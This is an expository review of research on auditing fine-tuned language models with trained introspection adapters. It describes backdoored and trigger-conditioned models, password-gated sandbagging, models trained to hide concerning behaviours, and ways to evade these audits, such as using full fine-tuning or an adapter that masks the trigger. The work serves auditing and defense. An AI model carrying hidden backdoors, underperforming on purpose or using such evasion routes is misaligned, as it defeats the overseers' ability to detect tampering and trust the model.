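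Goel and colleagues call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. An early form appears in Goel's MIT thesis, *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, from September 2025. The full paper followed in October and went to the ICLR conference in 2026. In the conference abstract, they call the adapter an "introspection adapter", a name later researchers kept.

### What fine-tuned models report without help

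The method builds on a finding by Betley and colleagues, published in early 2025, that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a behaviour that their training examples only demonstrated. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, but the term means only that a model's statements about its behaviour match the behaviour, even though no training example described it.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then asked it questions such as whether it prefers risk or safety. All of its answers matched its training. A coding model trained to write insecure code gave matching answers 82% of the time. Models trained to coax the user into saying a secret word gave matching answers 72%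 of the time when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

A small change to the model is enough to produce the effect. A rank-one LoRA correction to one matrix in one layer gave rates of 100%, 85%, 66% and 56% on the same four tests, and adding a single vector to the original model's activations did about as well. These vectors are specific to their tasks and don't give models a general ability to describe themselves. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and a vector from one task produced matching answers on the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

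The questions also made the task easier, since someone who asks a model for a one-word answer to "Is the code you write vulnerable?" already suspects the code. Little of the ability remains when the question is open and the behaviour appears only with a trigger, as Goel and colleagues found when they asked their secret-topic models directly. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), who later extended the method in *Introspection Adapters*, also call the untrained ability unreliable.

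### A task with an answer key

Interpretability researchers often can't check their results. If someone labels a latent "refusal", there is usually no independent record of what the latent stands for. Goel and colleagues propose a task that does have such a record, called WeightDiffQA. Given a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question q about how the two differ, the task is to answer q in plain language.

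Researchers can make model pairs with known answers by choosing the answer first. To get a pair for which the right answer is "Harry Potter", they instruct an ordinary chatbot to act as a fan of the books, collect its replies, and fine-tune M on them. Building a pair to fit an answer is easier than finding the answer from a pair. Researchers can build thousands of pairs this way, which gives them enough examples to train a method as well as test it.

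No one has solved this task in general. A company that suspects an insider of altering its model would want to ask whether the altered model does anything harmful, under what conditions, and for whose benefit. At the extreme, M could be a network with random weights and M′ a finished chatbot, so a question about the difference could concern anything the chatbot can do. Goel and colleagues study easy cases, in which each fine-tuned model learns one thing and each adapter answers one fixed question.

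### How the adapter learns

Imagine a program that takes in a weight difference τ and a question, and returns an answer. The awkward part is feeding it τ, which may have billions of entries. Goel and colleagues use the original model M as the program and feed in τ by adding it to M's weights, because M's layers already turn such changes into different text. M has had no practice at answering questions about τ, so it also gets an adapter A:

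(M + A) + τ = (M + τ) + A = M′ + A

Since the order of addition makes no difference, an auditor can equally well think of the method as adding weight differences to a reader, M + A, or as adding A to a fine-tuned model.

To train A, the researchers need n fine-tuned models M₁ to Mₙ, all made from the same M, each with a question q(i) and a correct answer y(i). They minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ log P(y(i,t) | q(i), y(i,1), …, y(i,t−1))

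Here y(i,t) is token t of the correct answer, and P is the probability that the model Mᵢ + A gives it. A one-token answer adds 4.6 to the sum if Mᵢ + A gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training changes only the numbers in A.

Within one test, every model gets the same question and the same adapter A, and only the weight difference varies. No fixed answer can keep the loss low, so A has to make the answer depend on what fine-tuning changed. The test is also clean because the question doesn't reveal the answer.

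To make the basketball model, for example, the researchers instruct GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to be a big fan of the NBA and to work basketball into every answer. It then answers 270 open-ended questions written in six styles. The training data includes each question in three forms, with a code that begins with 432, with a wrong code, and with no code. Fine-tuning makes the basketball answers more likely on the first form. On the other two, it penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, and it gives the form without a code five times the weight of the others.

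Making such a model by training a rank-one correction to Qwen3-8B takes about 42 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, which costs a little over two cents at $2 an hour. The training is this fast because the researchers train several corrections side by side on a shared copy of the original model. Making 4,760 models takes about 56 hours and costs about $112, not including the cost of writing the training answers. Goel and colleagues made more than 40,000 models in all.

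### Naming a hidden topic

The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the 4,760 models and tested it on the other 100. The held-out topics include the NBA, the Roman Senate, Lady Gaga and the Möbius strip. The language model o4-mini scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the true topic.

| Original model | Direct question | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the trigger | Diff Interpretation Tuning |
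|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger code, so the scores with it are an upper bound for black-box questioning. The adapter reaches that bound on the three larger models without the code in the question. On Qwen3-4B, 87% of its guesses got a 5 and none got a 1. It does worse on the two smallest models, and on Gemma3-1B 16% of its guesses got the lowest score.

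The judge was reasonably strict. It gave "Artistic Expression" for "Art Exhibitions" a 4 and "Looping" for "The Möbius Strip" a 2. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how similar two phrases are. Some of that measure's scores were poor, though. It rated "Halo" as close to "Halo Effect in Marketing" and "Pythia" as far from "Oracle of Delphi".

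Because twenty fixed questions are a weak baseline, Goel and colleagues also tested an agent. GPT-5.1 could send 20 messages of its choice to both the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the replies, much like the black-box agent in the tests of the Activation Difference Lens. It scored lower than the fixed questions. The researchers think this is because the fixed questions resemble those used in fine-tuning, and the model reveals its secret topic more easily on such questions. Raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B helped very little.

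The adapter's task is easier than an auditor's in two ways. First, the researchers drew the 100 held-out topics at random from the same list as the training topics. Four of the 100 concern quantum theory in some form, so the training set very probably contains topics similar to many of the held-out ones. Second, every model in training had a secret topic, so the adapter was never rewarded for answering "none" and would presumably name a topic even for a clean checkpoint. That is a serious gap for a company that doesn't yet know whether anyone tampered with its model.

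Using more training models raises the adapter's score a lot, up to a point. With four training models, the adapter for Qwen3-4B scored 1.19, which is no better than asking directly. It scored 3.24 with 72 models, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, but going up to 4,660 added almost nothing.

### Unfamiliar triggers and heavier fine-tuning

All the training models used a trigger of the same form, so perhaps the adapter only learned to imitate the effect of "Your SEP code is" inside the network and then name whatever subject came up. If so, it would fail on a model with a different kind of trigger, and an auditor doesn't know what kind an insider would choose.

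Goel and colleagues made test models that switch on when the message contains a zero-width space, an invisible character. The adapter, trained only on SEP codes, scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the code. The broader objection still applies, because a zero-width space is a single fixed signal and these models had the same sort of hidden behaviour as before, a fan persona for one topic. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as the user's political views in Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, differs much more from the training triggers. Goel and colleagues expect that wider coverage would need more varied training data, and they found that scores on the unfamiliar triggers rose with the number of training models.

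The adapter was trained only on models with rank-one corrections, but it worked about equally well on corrections of every rank up to 64, with average scores between 4.54 and 4.88. Results for plain fine-tuning were mixed. The adapter still scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B, but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43% of its guesses got the lowest score and 31% got the highest. Asking the same Qwen models 20 questions with the trigger gave a score of 4.53, so their secret topics could be found.

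A bigger adapter doesn't fix this. When the researchers varied the adapter rank from 1 to 128, performance on the fully fine-tuned models improved slightly up to rank 16 and then stopped improving. Training the adapter on some full fine-tunes might help more. Until someone shows that it does, an insider who wants to evade detection by this method has a reason to use full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

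### Recovering a headline from a hundred stories

A topic is only one or two words, so Goel and colleagues used invented news to test whether the method can produce a whole sentence. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,860 headlines, including one about a dragon boat race that thrilled crowds at a summer celebration in Vancouver. For each headline it wrote 100 stories, each in the voice of a character such as a skeptical thinker. The researchers instructed it to spread the headline's content thinly over the story, add filler between the relevant sentences, and avoid writing any sentence that looked like the headline.

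The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each set of 100 stories, this time with a rank-8 correction. They trained a new adapter on 8,760 of these models to answer the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" and tested it on the other 100 models. The Vancouver model learned about the race from stories that never stated the headline, so the adapter had to write the headline itself.

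| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions about the training data | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Ask for a story, then summarise it | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The direct question failed on all 100 models of each kind. The 20 questions were different wordings of a request for a one-sentence summary of the news in the model's latest training data. They relied on self-awareness the model had not been trained to have, and did slightly better than the direct question.

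The baseline of asking for a story works well because the model has learned to write stories about one event, but it could have been stronger. It used a single story per model, and Goel and colleagues attribute its lower score to details that appear in the story but not in the headline. Summarizing what ten stories have in common would remove most of those details and might close the gap. However, the baseline also used the exact request from the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't have.

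The adapter's wrong descriptions are as fluent and plausible as its correct ones, so an auditor who didn't know the true headlines would have no warning from the text. For a headline about officials moving money from library renovation to road repairs, the adapter wrote that officials delayed the road repairs. For one about campaigners getting armed officers removed from school campuses, it wrote that they got rid of school uniforms. For one about a revival of European folk dance in North American cities, it described a trend for urban gardening in Europe. Even its description for the Vancouver model, which got full marks, adds a crowd of over 10,000 that the headline doesn't mention.

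### An adapter for one kind of change only

The two adapters do nearly the same job, making a fine-tuned model name the subject of its training, but both failed when Goel and colleagues swapped them.

| Adapter | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
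| None (direct question) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter answered the question it was trained on, and o4-mini converted the reply to the other task's format. The format explains some of the drop in scores, since a full headline can't be reconstructed from "dragon boats". But a reply with the correct subject should have scored at least a 2 or a 3 for sharing a theme, and 84% of the topic adapter's replies on the Qwen news models scored a 1, so it apparently didn't pick up the subject at all.

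Goel and colleagues attribute the limited generalisation to small, uniform training data, and Shenoy and colleagues later got much broader generalisation from larger models and more varied training behaviours. Adding variety takes a lot of compute because every training example is a whole fine-tuned model. A tool that learns to interpret activations can draw its examples from ordinary text, which takes very little compute.

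Training the adapter on questions that need no fine-tuned model, such as which two tokens the model would write after "She walked to", might not give it the same advantage. The model can answer by continuing the phrase, so the adapter might never learn to use information inside the network. An activation reader can't take this shortcut because it receives a few internal vectors and never sees the phrase.

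The swap is the most discouraging result for the insider case. The company can build adapters for the kinds of tampering it thinks of, but it has no reason to expect them to describe other kinds.

### No trigger in 500 attempts

An auditor who learns that the suspect checkpoint has a secret interest in basketball will want to know what triggers it. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter on the same fine-tuned models to give the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 right on each of the five original models, which is no better than chance, since random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts. The adapter had plenty of training data, with 4,660 training models for 1,000 possible codes, so each code appeared four or five times on average.

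They suggest that finding the trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour. Their analogy is a short program that computes a hash of its input, a value that nobody knows how to work backwards from, and returns "yes" if the hash equals a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can list its possible outputs, but finding an input that makes it return "yes" is practically impossible. By this analogy, the adapter only has to make some form of the hidden behaviour happen, while naming the trigger would mean running the network's detector for it in reverse.

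Goel and colleagues call this partly speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The fine-tuned network, unlike a hash function, was not designed to resist inversion. Khilar's statistic also recovers a word of the trigger from the weights of small models without running them, which would be impossible if every trigger were as well hidden as a hash function's input.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, favour another explanation, the reversal curse: a language model that has learned to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. Backdoor training teaches a model to go from trigger to misbehaviour, but not the reverse. They put five kinds of backdoor into models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked each model to name its own trigger. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 to 1, and the scores were close to zero. Adding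 reversed training examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt, raised the score to 0.008 at most. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's group had found that such examples do work on much larger models.

The next step was reinforcement learning. The poisoned model proposes a trigger, a program attaches it to ten requests, and the reward depends on how often the model misbehaves, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, the scores were between 0.54 and 1. For the trigger "SUDO", which makes the model comply with harmful requests, the reward rose sharply within about 20 steps.

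The result doesn't transfer directly to the insider case. The auditor has to know the kind of misbehaviour in advance for the program to assign rewards. The reinforcement learning also started from models trained on reversed copies of the poisoned examples, including the triggers, and the auditor doesn't have those examples because the insider kept them. The search is still useful, and Goel and colleagues suggest combining it with self-description, which can give the search a target. If the adapter has named basketball, for example, a program can try candidate triggers and count the references to basketball.

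Such a search may find something other than the real trigger. In the test with insecure code, Shen and colleagues' model produced ordinary phrases that weren't the implanted trigger but still led to insecure code. An early experiment by the Diff Interpretation Tuning team had a similar result. The team trained a soft prompt, a series of adjustable vectors placed in the original model's input, until the original model behaved like the fine-tuned one. The soft prompt worked, but it resembled neither the trigger nor the true description of the change.

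### What the adapter responds to

The adapter changes the network that it is supposed to describe. In a given layer of the combined model, the weights are W₀ + ΔW + A, where W₀ is the base model's weights, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and A here is the adapter's change to that layer. The fine-tuning contributes ΔW·x̃ to the layer's output, where x̃ is the input as altered by the adapter in earlier layers. Without the adapter, the fine-tuning would contribute ΔW·x, where x is the unaltered input.

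In the two-number layer with the correction b·aᵀ, an adapter can hide the trigger or make it seem present when it isn't. The correction adds nothing for the input (1, 1) and an extra output of length 1 for (3, 1). If the adapter subtracts 2 from the first number, (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), so the correction adds nothing and leaves no evidence of the trigger to report. If the adapter instead adds 2, (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), and the correction responds as though the trigger were present.

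The second case may be close to how the method works. The developers have a similar intuition, that the adapter first brings out the hidden concept and then puts it into the form of an answer. The first case is the risk that Goel and colleagues point out. While the adapter is attached, neither the original model nor the unaltered fine-tuned model is available for comparison. They suggest designs that give the reader access to the network both with and without the weight difference.

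They also leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations. The adapter receives only activations, so in practice the question is whether the fine-tuned model's activations already contain the answer when someone asks about its training, or whether the adapter has to make the changed weights produce it.

Some later results favour the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations recovered facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into that model, although the input text didn't mention them. Shenoy and colleagues found that a single fixed vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, made correct self-descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A rank-one adapter at one layer reached 69% of the performance of a full adapter. The fixed vector is the same for every fine-tuned model,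 so it can't contain the answers, and the information must already have been easy to access in the models. Weights alone can also be enough. The models in *LoRAcles* take a LoRA correction as input and answer questions about it, and they had some success at naming triggers defined by meaning.

The adapter's weights only hint at how it works. Goel and colleagues measured the size of the adapter and of the fine-tuning corrections in each layer of Qwen3-4B. Both were larger in the second half of the network, and the corrections varied from topic to topic, so the adapter probably doesn't copy the answer from one fixed place.

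A tool that relies on traces in the activations will miss a rare behaviour that leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The hidden-topic models come fairly close to having such a behaviour, because their training penalised any departure from the original model's predictions when the code was absent. The adapter still named their topics, which is some evidence that it does more than amplify existing traces. However, the penalty applied only to the predictions, so the activations could still have changed.

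## Extending self-description to more behaviours and to side effects

The adapters of Goel and colleagues could describe only the kind of change they were trained on. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reported an adapter that can describe many more kinds. Like Goel and colleagues, they trained one LoRA adapter across many fine-tuned copies of a single model, but they used more varied behaviours and added a second training stage to reduce invented answers. Their main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest model Goel and colleagues used.

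### Eight kinds of behaviour

The 682 training models fall into eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Now and then adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
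| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, sometimes alongside unrelated quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only when given a password |

For most categories, Shenoy and colleagues instructed a model to behave in the chosen way, and a second model removed answers that didn't show the behaviour. The adapter is trained to produce a first-person sentence describing the behaviour, for example that the model adds errors when asked to fix spelling.

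An adapter trained on such data might learn to exploit accidental clues. To prevent this, the researchers had another model rewrite the rule-of-thumb models' answers, keeping the choice but removing any mention of the rule. A model could then learn to pick the cheapest home from examples that don't give price as the reason. The researchers also trained each backdoor model on 1,000 examples in which a trigger it should ignore leads to an ordinary answer. For the rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the 10,000 training conversations show the behaviour. Minder and colleagues weakened the traces in their false-fact models with far less dilution.

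The measure of success is the verbalization rate, the share of a model's answers that correctly state its implanted behaviour. A language model grades the answers under lenient instructions. For a model that gives very long answers, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct. For a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, a claim that it brings up animal welfare in every conversation also counts, though an auditor would mainly want to know about the withholding. An answer can also be marked correct without naming the trigger, so a high rate doesn't show that the adapter can name triggers. For the rule-of-thumb models, the question already names the type of task, which gives away part of the answer.

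### Preferring accurate reports to invented ones

The first training stage raises the probability of the correct description but doesn't single out any particular wrong one. Shenoy and colleagues therefore add direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimises

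L = −log σ( β · [ log(P(y⁺)/P_ref(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here P is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the answer with the current adapter, and P_ref is the probability with the adapter from the end of the first stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start P equals P_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

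To build the pairs, the researchers keep 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage. They then run the adapter on the models that have those behaviours, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They use held-out models because the adapter has already learned the right answers for the others and would make few natural mistakes on them. They also add the true description with a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1. Any two descriptions of the same model can form a pair if the better one scores at least 7 and the worse one scores at least 2 points less.

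The judge's instructions include the example of a model that attaches a caution label to every sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. A description of this model gets an 8 if it mentions a safety precaution requiring protective gear, a 6 if it is about wearing steel-toed boots, and a 1 if it describes some unrelated behaviour. The 8 can be paired with either of the others. The 6 can't be paired with the 1, although it is clearly better, because a 6 isn't accurate enough to reward.

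On the 70B model, the second stage raised verbalization rates on held-out behaviours and on unfamiliar models, with the largest gains on the obscured-harm category and on AuditBench. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that a team including several of the same researchers had trained to hide concerning behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues think the second stage works by suppressing invented reports. But the verbalization rate counts only correct reports on models that have a behaviour, so it can't show whether false reports on clean models became less common. They also suggest that part of the gain may come from replacing some first-stage training that wasn't helping, because an adapter trained without DPO on only 40% of the behaviours did just as well on AuditBench.

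### Model size and variety

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of the three changes. They trained adapters on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using the same five categories and only the first stage. On held-out behaviours, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

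Training on more categories of behaviour also helps. On the 14B model, adapters trained on one category reached 20.5% on held-out behaviours, and an adapter trained on seven reached 64.4%. Part of this rise may occur just because the seven categories cover every kind of behaviour in the held-out set. On AuditBench, whose models resemble none of the training categories, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped rising.

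So variety alone doesn't help a 14B adapter much with unfamiliar behaviours. The 70B adapters did better. Those trained without the harmless roles correctly described AuditBench's harmful behaviours about 40% of the time, averaged across different selections of seven categories.

Adding more models of the same kind helps much less. Goel and colleagues gained almost nothing beyond about 1,200 models. The 70B adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours also kept most of its performance on held-out ones. On the 14B model, cutting the number of questions per training model from 100 to 12 lowered the verbalization rate by only 6%. An organisation building such an adapter would do better to add new kinds of behaviour than more examples of old ones. However, Shenoy and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond six categories and can't yet say how to choose them.

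*LoRAcles* produces its training models more easily, by fine-tuning LoRAs on small sets of ordinary pretraining documents. The questions are about those documents, so nobody has to invent behaviours, which made it possible to train on up to 100,000 LoRAs. Performance rose smoothly with the number of LoRAs, though according to the paper, going further may require changes to the method.

### What a very small adapter can bring out

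Shenoy and colleagues tried both a single vector and a rank-one adapter on Qwen3-14B. The rank-one adapter is the stronger result because it reached 69% of the full adapter's performance with little room to store descriptions of its own. The vector increased the rate 2.38-fold, but the rate without an adapter was under 10% in the size experiment, so the rate with the vector is probably still below a quarter of answers.

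Single-layer adapters worked better the later the layer, up to the middle of the network, and worse after that. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter moves the model into a state in which it reports on itself, and that this must happen early enough for the remaining layers to put the information into words.

They looked for that information with the Logit Lens. For the quirk about caution labels, they listed 1,650 related tokens and checked how high these ranked at each layer. Even without an adapter, related words ranked high in some layers, both while the model processed the question and while it generated its answer, but they faded before the last layers and didn't reach the output. With a rank-one adapter at layer 20, related words appeared at more tokens and lasted through the final layers. This evidence comes from a single quirk that shows up in every sentence the model generates,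 so one would expect it to leave a constant trace.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter that helps a model put its own internal vectors into words, leaving all of the model's weights unchanged. The adapter only multiplies the vector by one number and adds one fixed vector. On a test of identifying the topic a vector stands for, the model's first answer was right 94% of the time with the adapter and 1% without it. The adapter's benefit grew with model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it grew faster than the models' general ability to produce such descriptions.

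Both groups read this as evidence that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already holds. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of *Looking Inward* (2024), which reserves the word for knowledge of facts about a model that nobody could derive from its training data. Reporting the caution-label quirk wouldn't qualify, since anyone who read the fine-tuning examples would see the quirk. The distinction makes little practical difference to a company that lacks those examples because an insider kept them.

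### Behaviours that the adapter reports by mistake

An adapter tends to report a behaviour from its training set even when the model has none of those behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues describe the rate of false reports as high, and worst on the original model, before any fine-tuning. As with the topic adapter of Goel and colleagues, "none" was never the right answer in training. The adapter can't learn that answer from the preference pairs either, because the best description in each set always names a behaviour.

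In one example, a second language model condensed the adapter's answers about a model that complies with encrypted harmful requests into the five most likely behaviours. The first was that the model plays down medical emergencies and discourages people from seeking urgent care, which was described in the summary as consistent across several test scenarios. This was a common hallucination of the adapter, and the true behaviour was listed second.

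The adapter also often reported sandbagging falsely, claiming some form of deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of cases for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. In a hypothetical example, an adapter reports a behaviour for half of the models that have it and 15% of those that don't. If an auditor checked 1,000 models, of which 20 had the behaviour, the adapter would report it correctly for 10 and falsely for 147, so only about one report in 16 would be true.

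The mix of training data also biases the reports. When the researchers added the models with harmless roles to the 70B adapter's training data, its rate of correct reports on AuditBench's harmful behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. An adapter trained only on harmful behaviour would presumably report harmful behaviour too often, so an adapter's answer depends partly on how common each kind of behaviour was in its training data, and not only on the model under audit.

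Asking about one behaviour at a time may help. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of the adapter partly on questions such as whether the model has a given behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of these correctly. But the auditor must already have a behaviour in mind, perhaps from the adapter's open-ended reports. The method in *LoRAcles* also invents behaviours and finds only the most prominent changes.

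### Side effects that nobody intended

In all of this work, researchers choose a behaviour, train it into a model, and ask the adapter to name it. Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data is enough to weaken a model's refusals, so a firm that fine-tunes a model on customer-support dialogues might loosen its safeguards without noticing. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, train adapters to report such side effects.

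They couldn't choose the right answers in advance, so they measured them. From Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, they collected 213 fine-tunes, 121 of them made from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma3-12B. Judging by their names, these include a medical question-answerer, a model that talks like a pirate and one for the Occitan language. Every fine-tuned model and both originals answered 1,523 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks, which the researchers sorted into 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. GPT-5.6 Luna marked each answer from 1 (a complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift in category c is the difference between the average marks:

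Δe(c) = e(c, fine-tuned) − e(c, original)

A model counts as largely unchanged on a subject if its average mark shifts by less than 0.08, slightly riskier or safer if the mark shifts by 0.08 to 0.60, and substantially riskier or safer if it shifts by more. For example, if the average mark on cyberattack requests rises from 1.40 to 1.55, the adapter should answer that the model became slightly riskier on cyberattacks.

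The fine-tunes became riskier on average in many categories. For Qwen, the shift was relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both families became safer on average on copyright. In many categories the fine-tunes differed from one another by more than the average shift, so knowing the original model isn't enough to predict how a particular fine-tune changed.

Some of the labels are probably unreliable. The political persuasion category has only 20 requests, so raising one answer's score from 1 to 3 raises the average by 0.10, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". Some of the changes are also not side effects. Judging by their names, several models were trained to refuse requests or reason safely, and six were taught false facts, including one set about baking cakes. Seventeen of the 99 Qwen models used for training are checkpoints from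 three series by one group, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

### Separate branches for the original output and the update

The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter of Yoshida and colleagues changes what the adapter receives in each layer. Write h_base = W₀x for the output that the original weights give for an input x, and Δh for what the fine-tuning's LoRA adds to it. With a standard introspection adapter, the layer's output is

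h = h_base + Δh + B·A·x

where A and B are the adapter's two small matrices. The adapter works only from x, and its contribution simply joins the sum. The new adapter gives

h = h_base + B·[ A_base·LN(h_base) ; A_Δ·LN(Δh) ]

The matrix A_base compresses the original output to 8 numbers, and A_Δ compresses the fine-tuning update to another 8. The semicolon means that the two lists are joined end to end, and B turns the 16 numbers into a vector of the layer's usual size. The update Δh is no longer added directly and reaches later layers only through the adapter, so the network that answers the question is the original model with the adapter's output added in every layer. Goel and colleagues had suggested giving the reader access to the network with and without the weight difference. This design does this only partly, because x already contains the adapter's effects from earlier layers.

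LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, before a learned rescaling. In the small example from the start, the correction b·aᵀ produced an update of (0, 0.05) on one input and (0, 1) on another. Layer normalisation turns both into (−1, 1). The adapter therefore receives a weak update on ordinary text as clearly as a full response to the trigger, but it doesn't receive the size of the update.

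Yoshida and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time, on Qwen models and safety categories that the adapter hadn't seen in training. They scored the five-way labels with macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The full design scored 32.5. The score fell to 18.4 when both branches received only the original output, and to 17.4 when both received only the update. It fell to 17.5 when both received the sum of the two, which is the fine-tuned layer's normal output. The sum combines the same information, but the adapter can't separate the update from the original output. Removing layer normalisation lowered the score to 24.1, and adding Δh back into the layer's output lowered it to 26.6. These last two scores varied a lot over three training runs, with standard deviations of 8.3 and 7.4.

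However, the full design did worse than the adapter that received the sum on new models with familiar categories when only the direction of the shift counted (macro-F1 of 57.9 against 65.3). The researchers ran these comparisons only on Qwen.

To find where the answer forms, the researchers took ten pairs of fine-tuned models, each with one that had become safer in some category and one that had become riskier. They gave both models the same question and the same opening to the answer, "I became slightly". They then copied activations from one model into the other, one component at a time, and checked whether the next word moved from "safer" towards "riskier" or the reverse. Copying the outputs of the original weights in the late feed-forward layers had the largest effects. Both models share those weights, so the outputs can differ only because their inputs do, and the relevant information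 must have come from earlier layers. Copying Δh alone had a stronger effect in the new adapter than in the standard one, where it sometimes moved the answer in the wrong direction. The researchers chose only pairs that answered correctly for all 50 wordings of the question, so the result describes cases where the adapter works.

### Comparison with a majority guess and a probe

An adapter that reports safety shifts has to outperform simple baselines. One always gives the most common label. Another is a probe, a small classifier that Yoshida and colleagues trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden activations at the last token of the question. It picks a label without writing any text.

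They trained everything on nine categories and held out four. They also held out some fine-tuned models for testing and never put models by the same uploader in both the training and test sets. The table gives the average of eight scores, which are accuracy and macro-F1 on the three-way and five-way labels for both model families.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
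|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The probe does best in the middle column. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that it benefits from regularities in the models it has already seen. A model that became riskier in nine categories has probably become riskier in the other four, so a classifier that recognises the model can predict those four fairly well. Recognising familiar models wouldn't help an auditor examining a new suspect checkpoint, for which the other two columns matter more.

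The average in the last column also hides a difference between the model families. The next table shows the three-way labels (safer, unchanged or riskier) for new models and new categories.

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro-F1 | Gemma accuracy | Gemma macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 48.4% | 21.7 | 51.0% | 22.5 |
| Probe | 45.0% | 39.4 | 47.1% | 33.1 |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 33.8 | 43.6% | 36.7 |
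| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 43.5 | 51.9% | 26.3 |

On Qwen, the delta-aware adapter is clearly the best of the four. On Gemma, it is less than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and its macro-F1 is closer to that baseline's than to the probe's. It probably gives the most common label most of the time. Accuracy alone would not show this, because a method that never uses the rarer labels can still be right about half the time. The test is also small, with 12 Qwen models and 9 Gemma models held out.

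The researchers also asked the fine-tuned models directly, without an adapter. The models scored worse than random guessing, but this is weak evidence about what they contain. An answer counted as correct only if it included exactly one of the five label phrases, and the models had not been taught to use those phrases.

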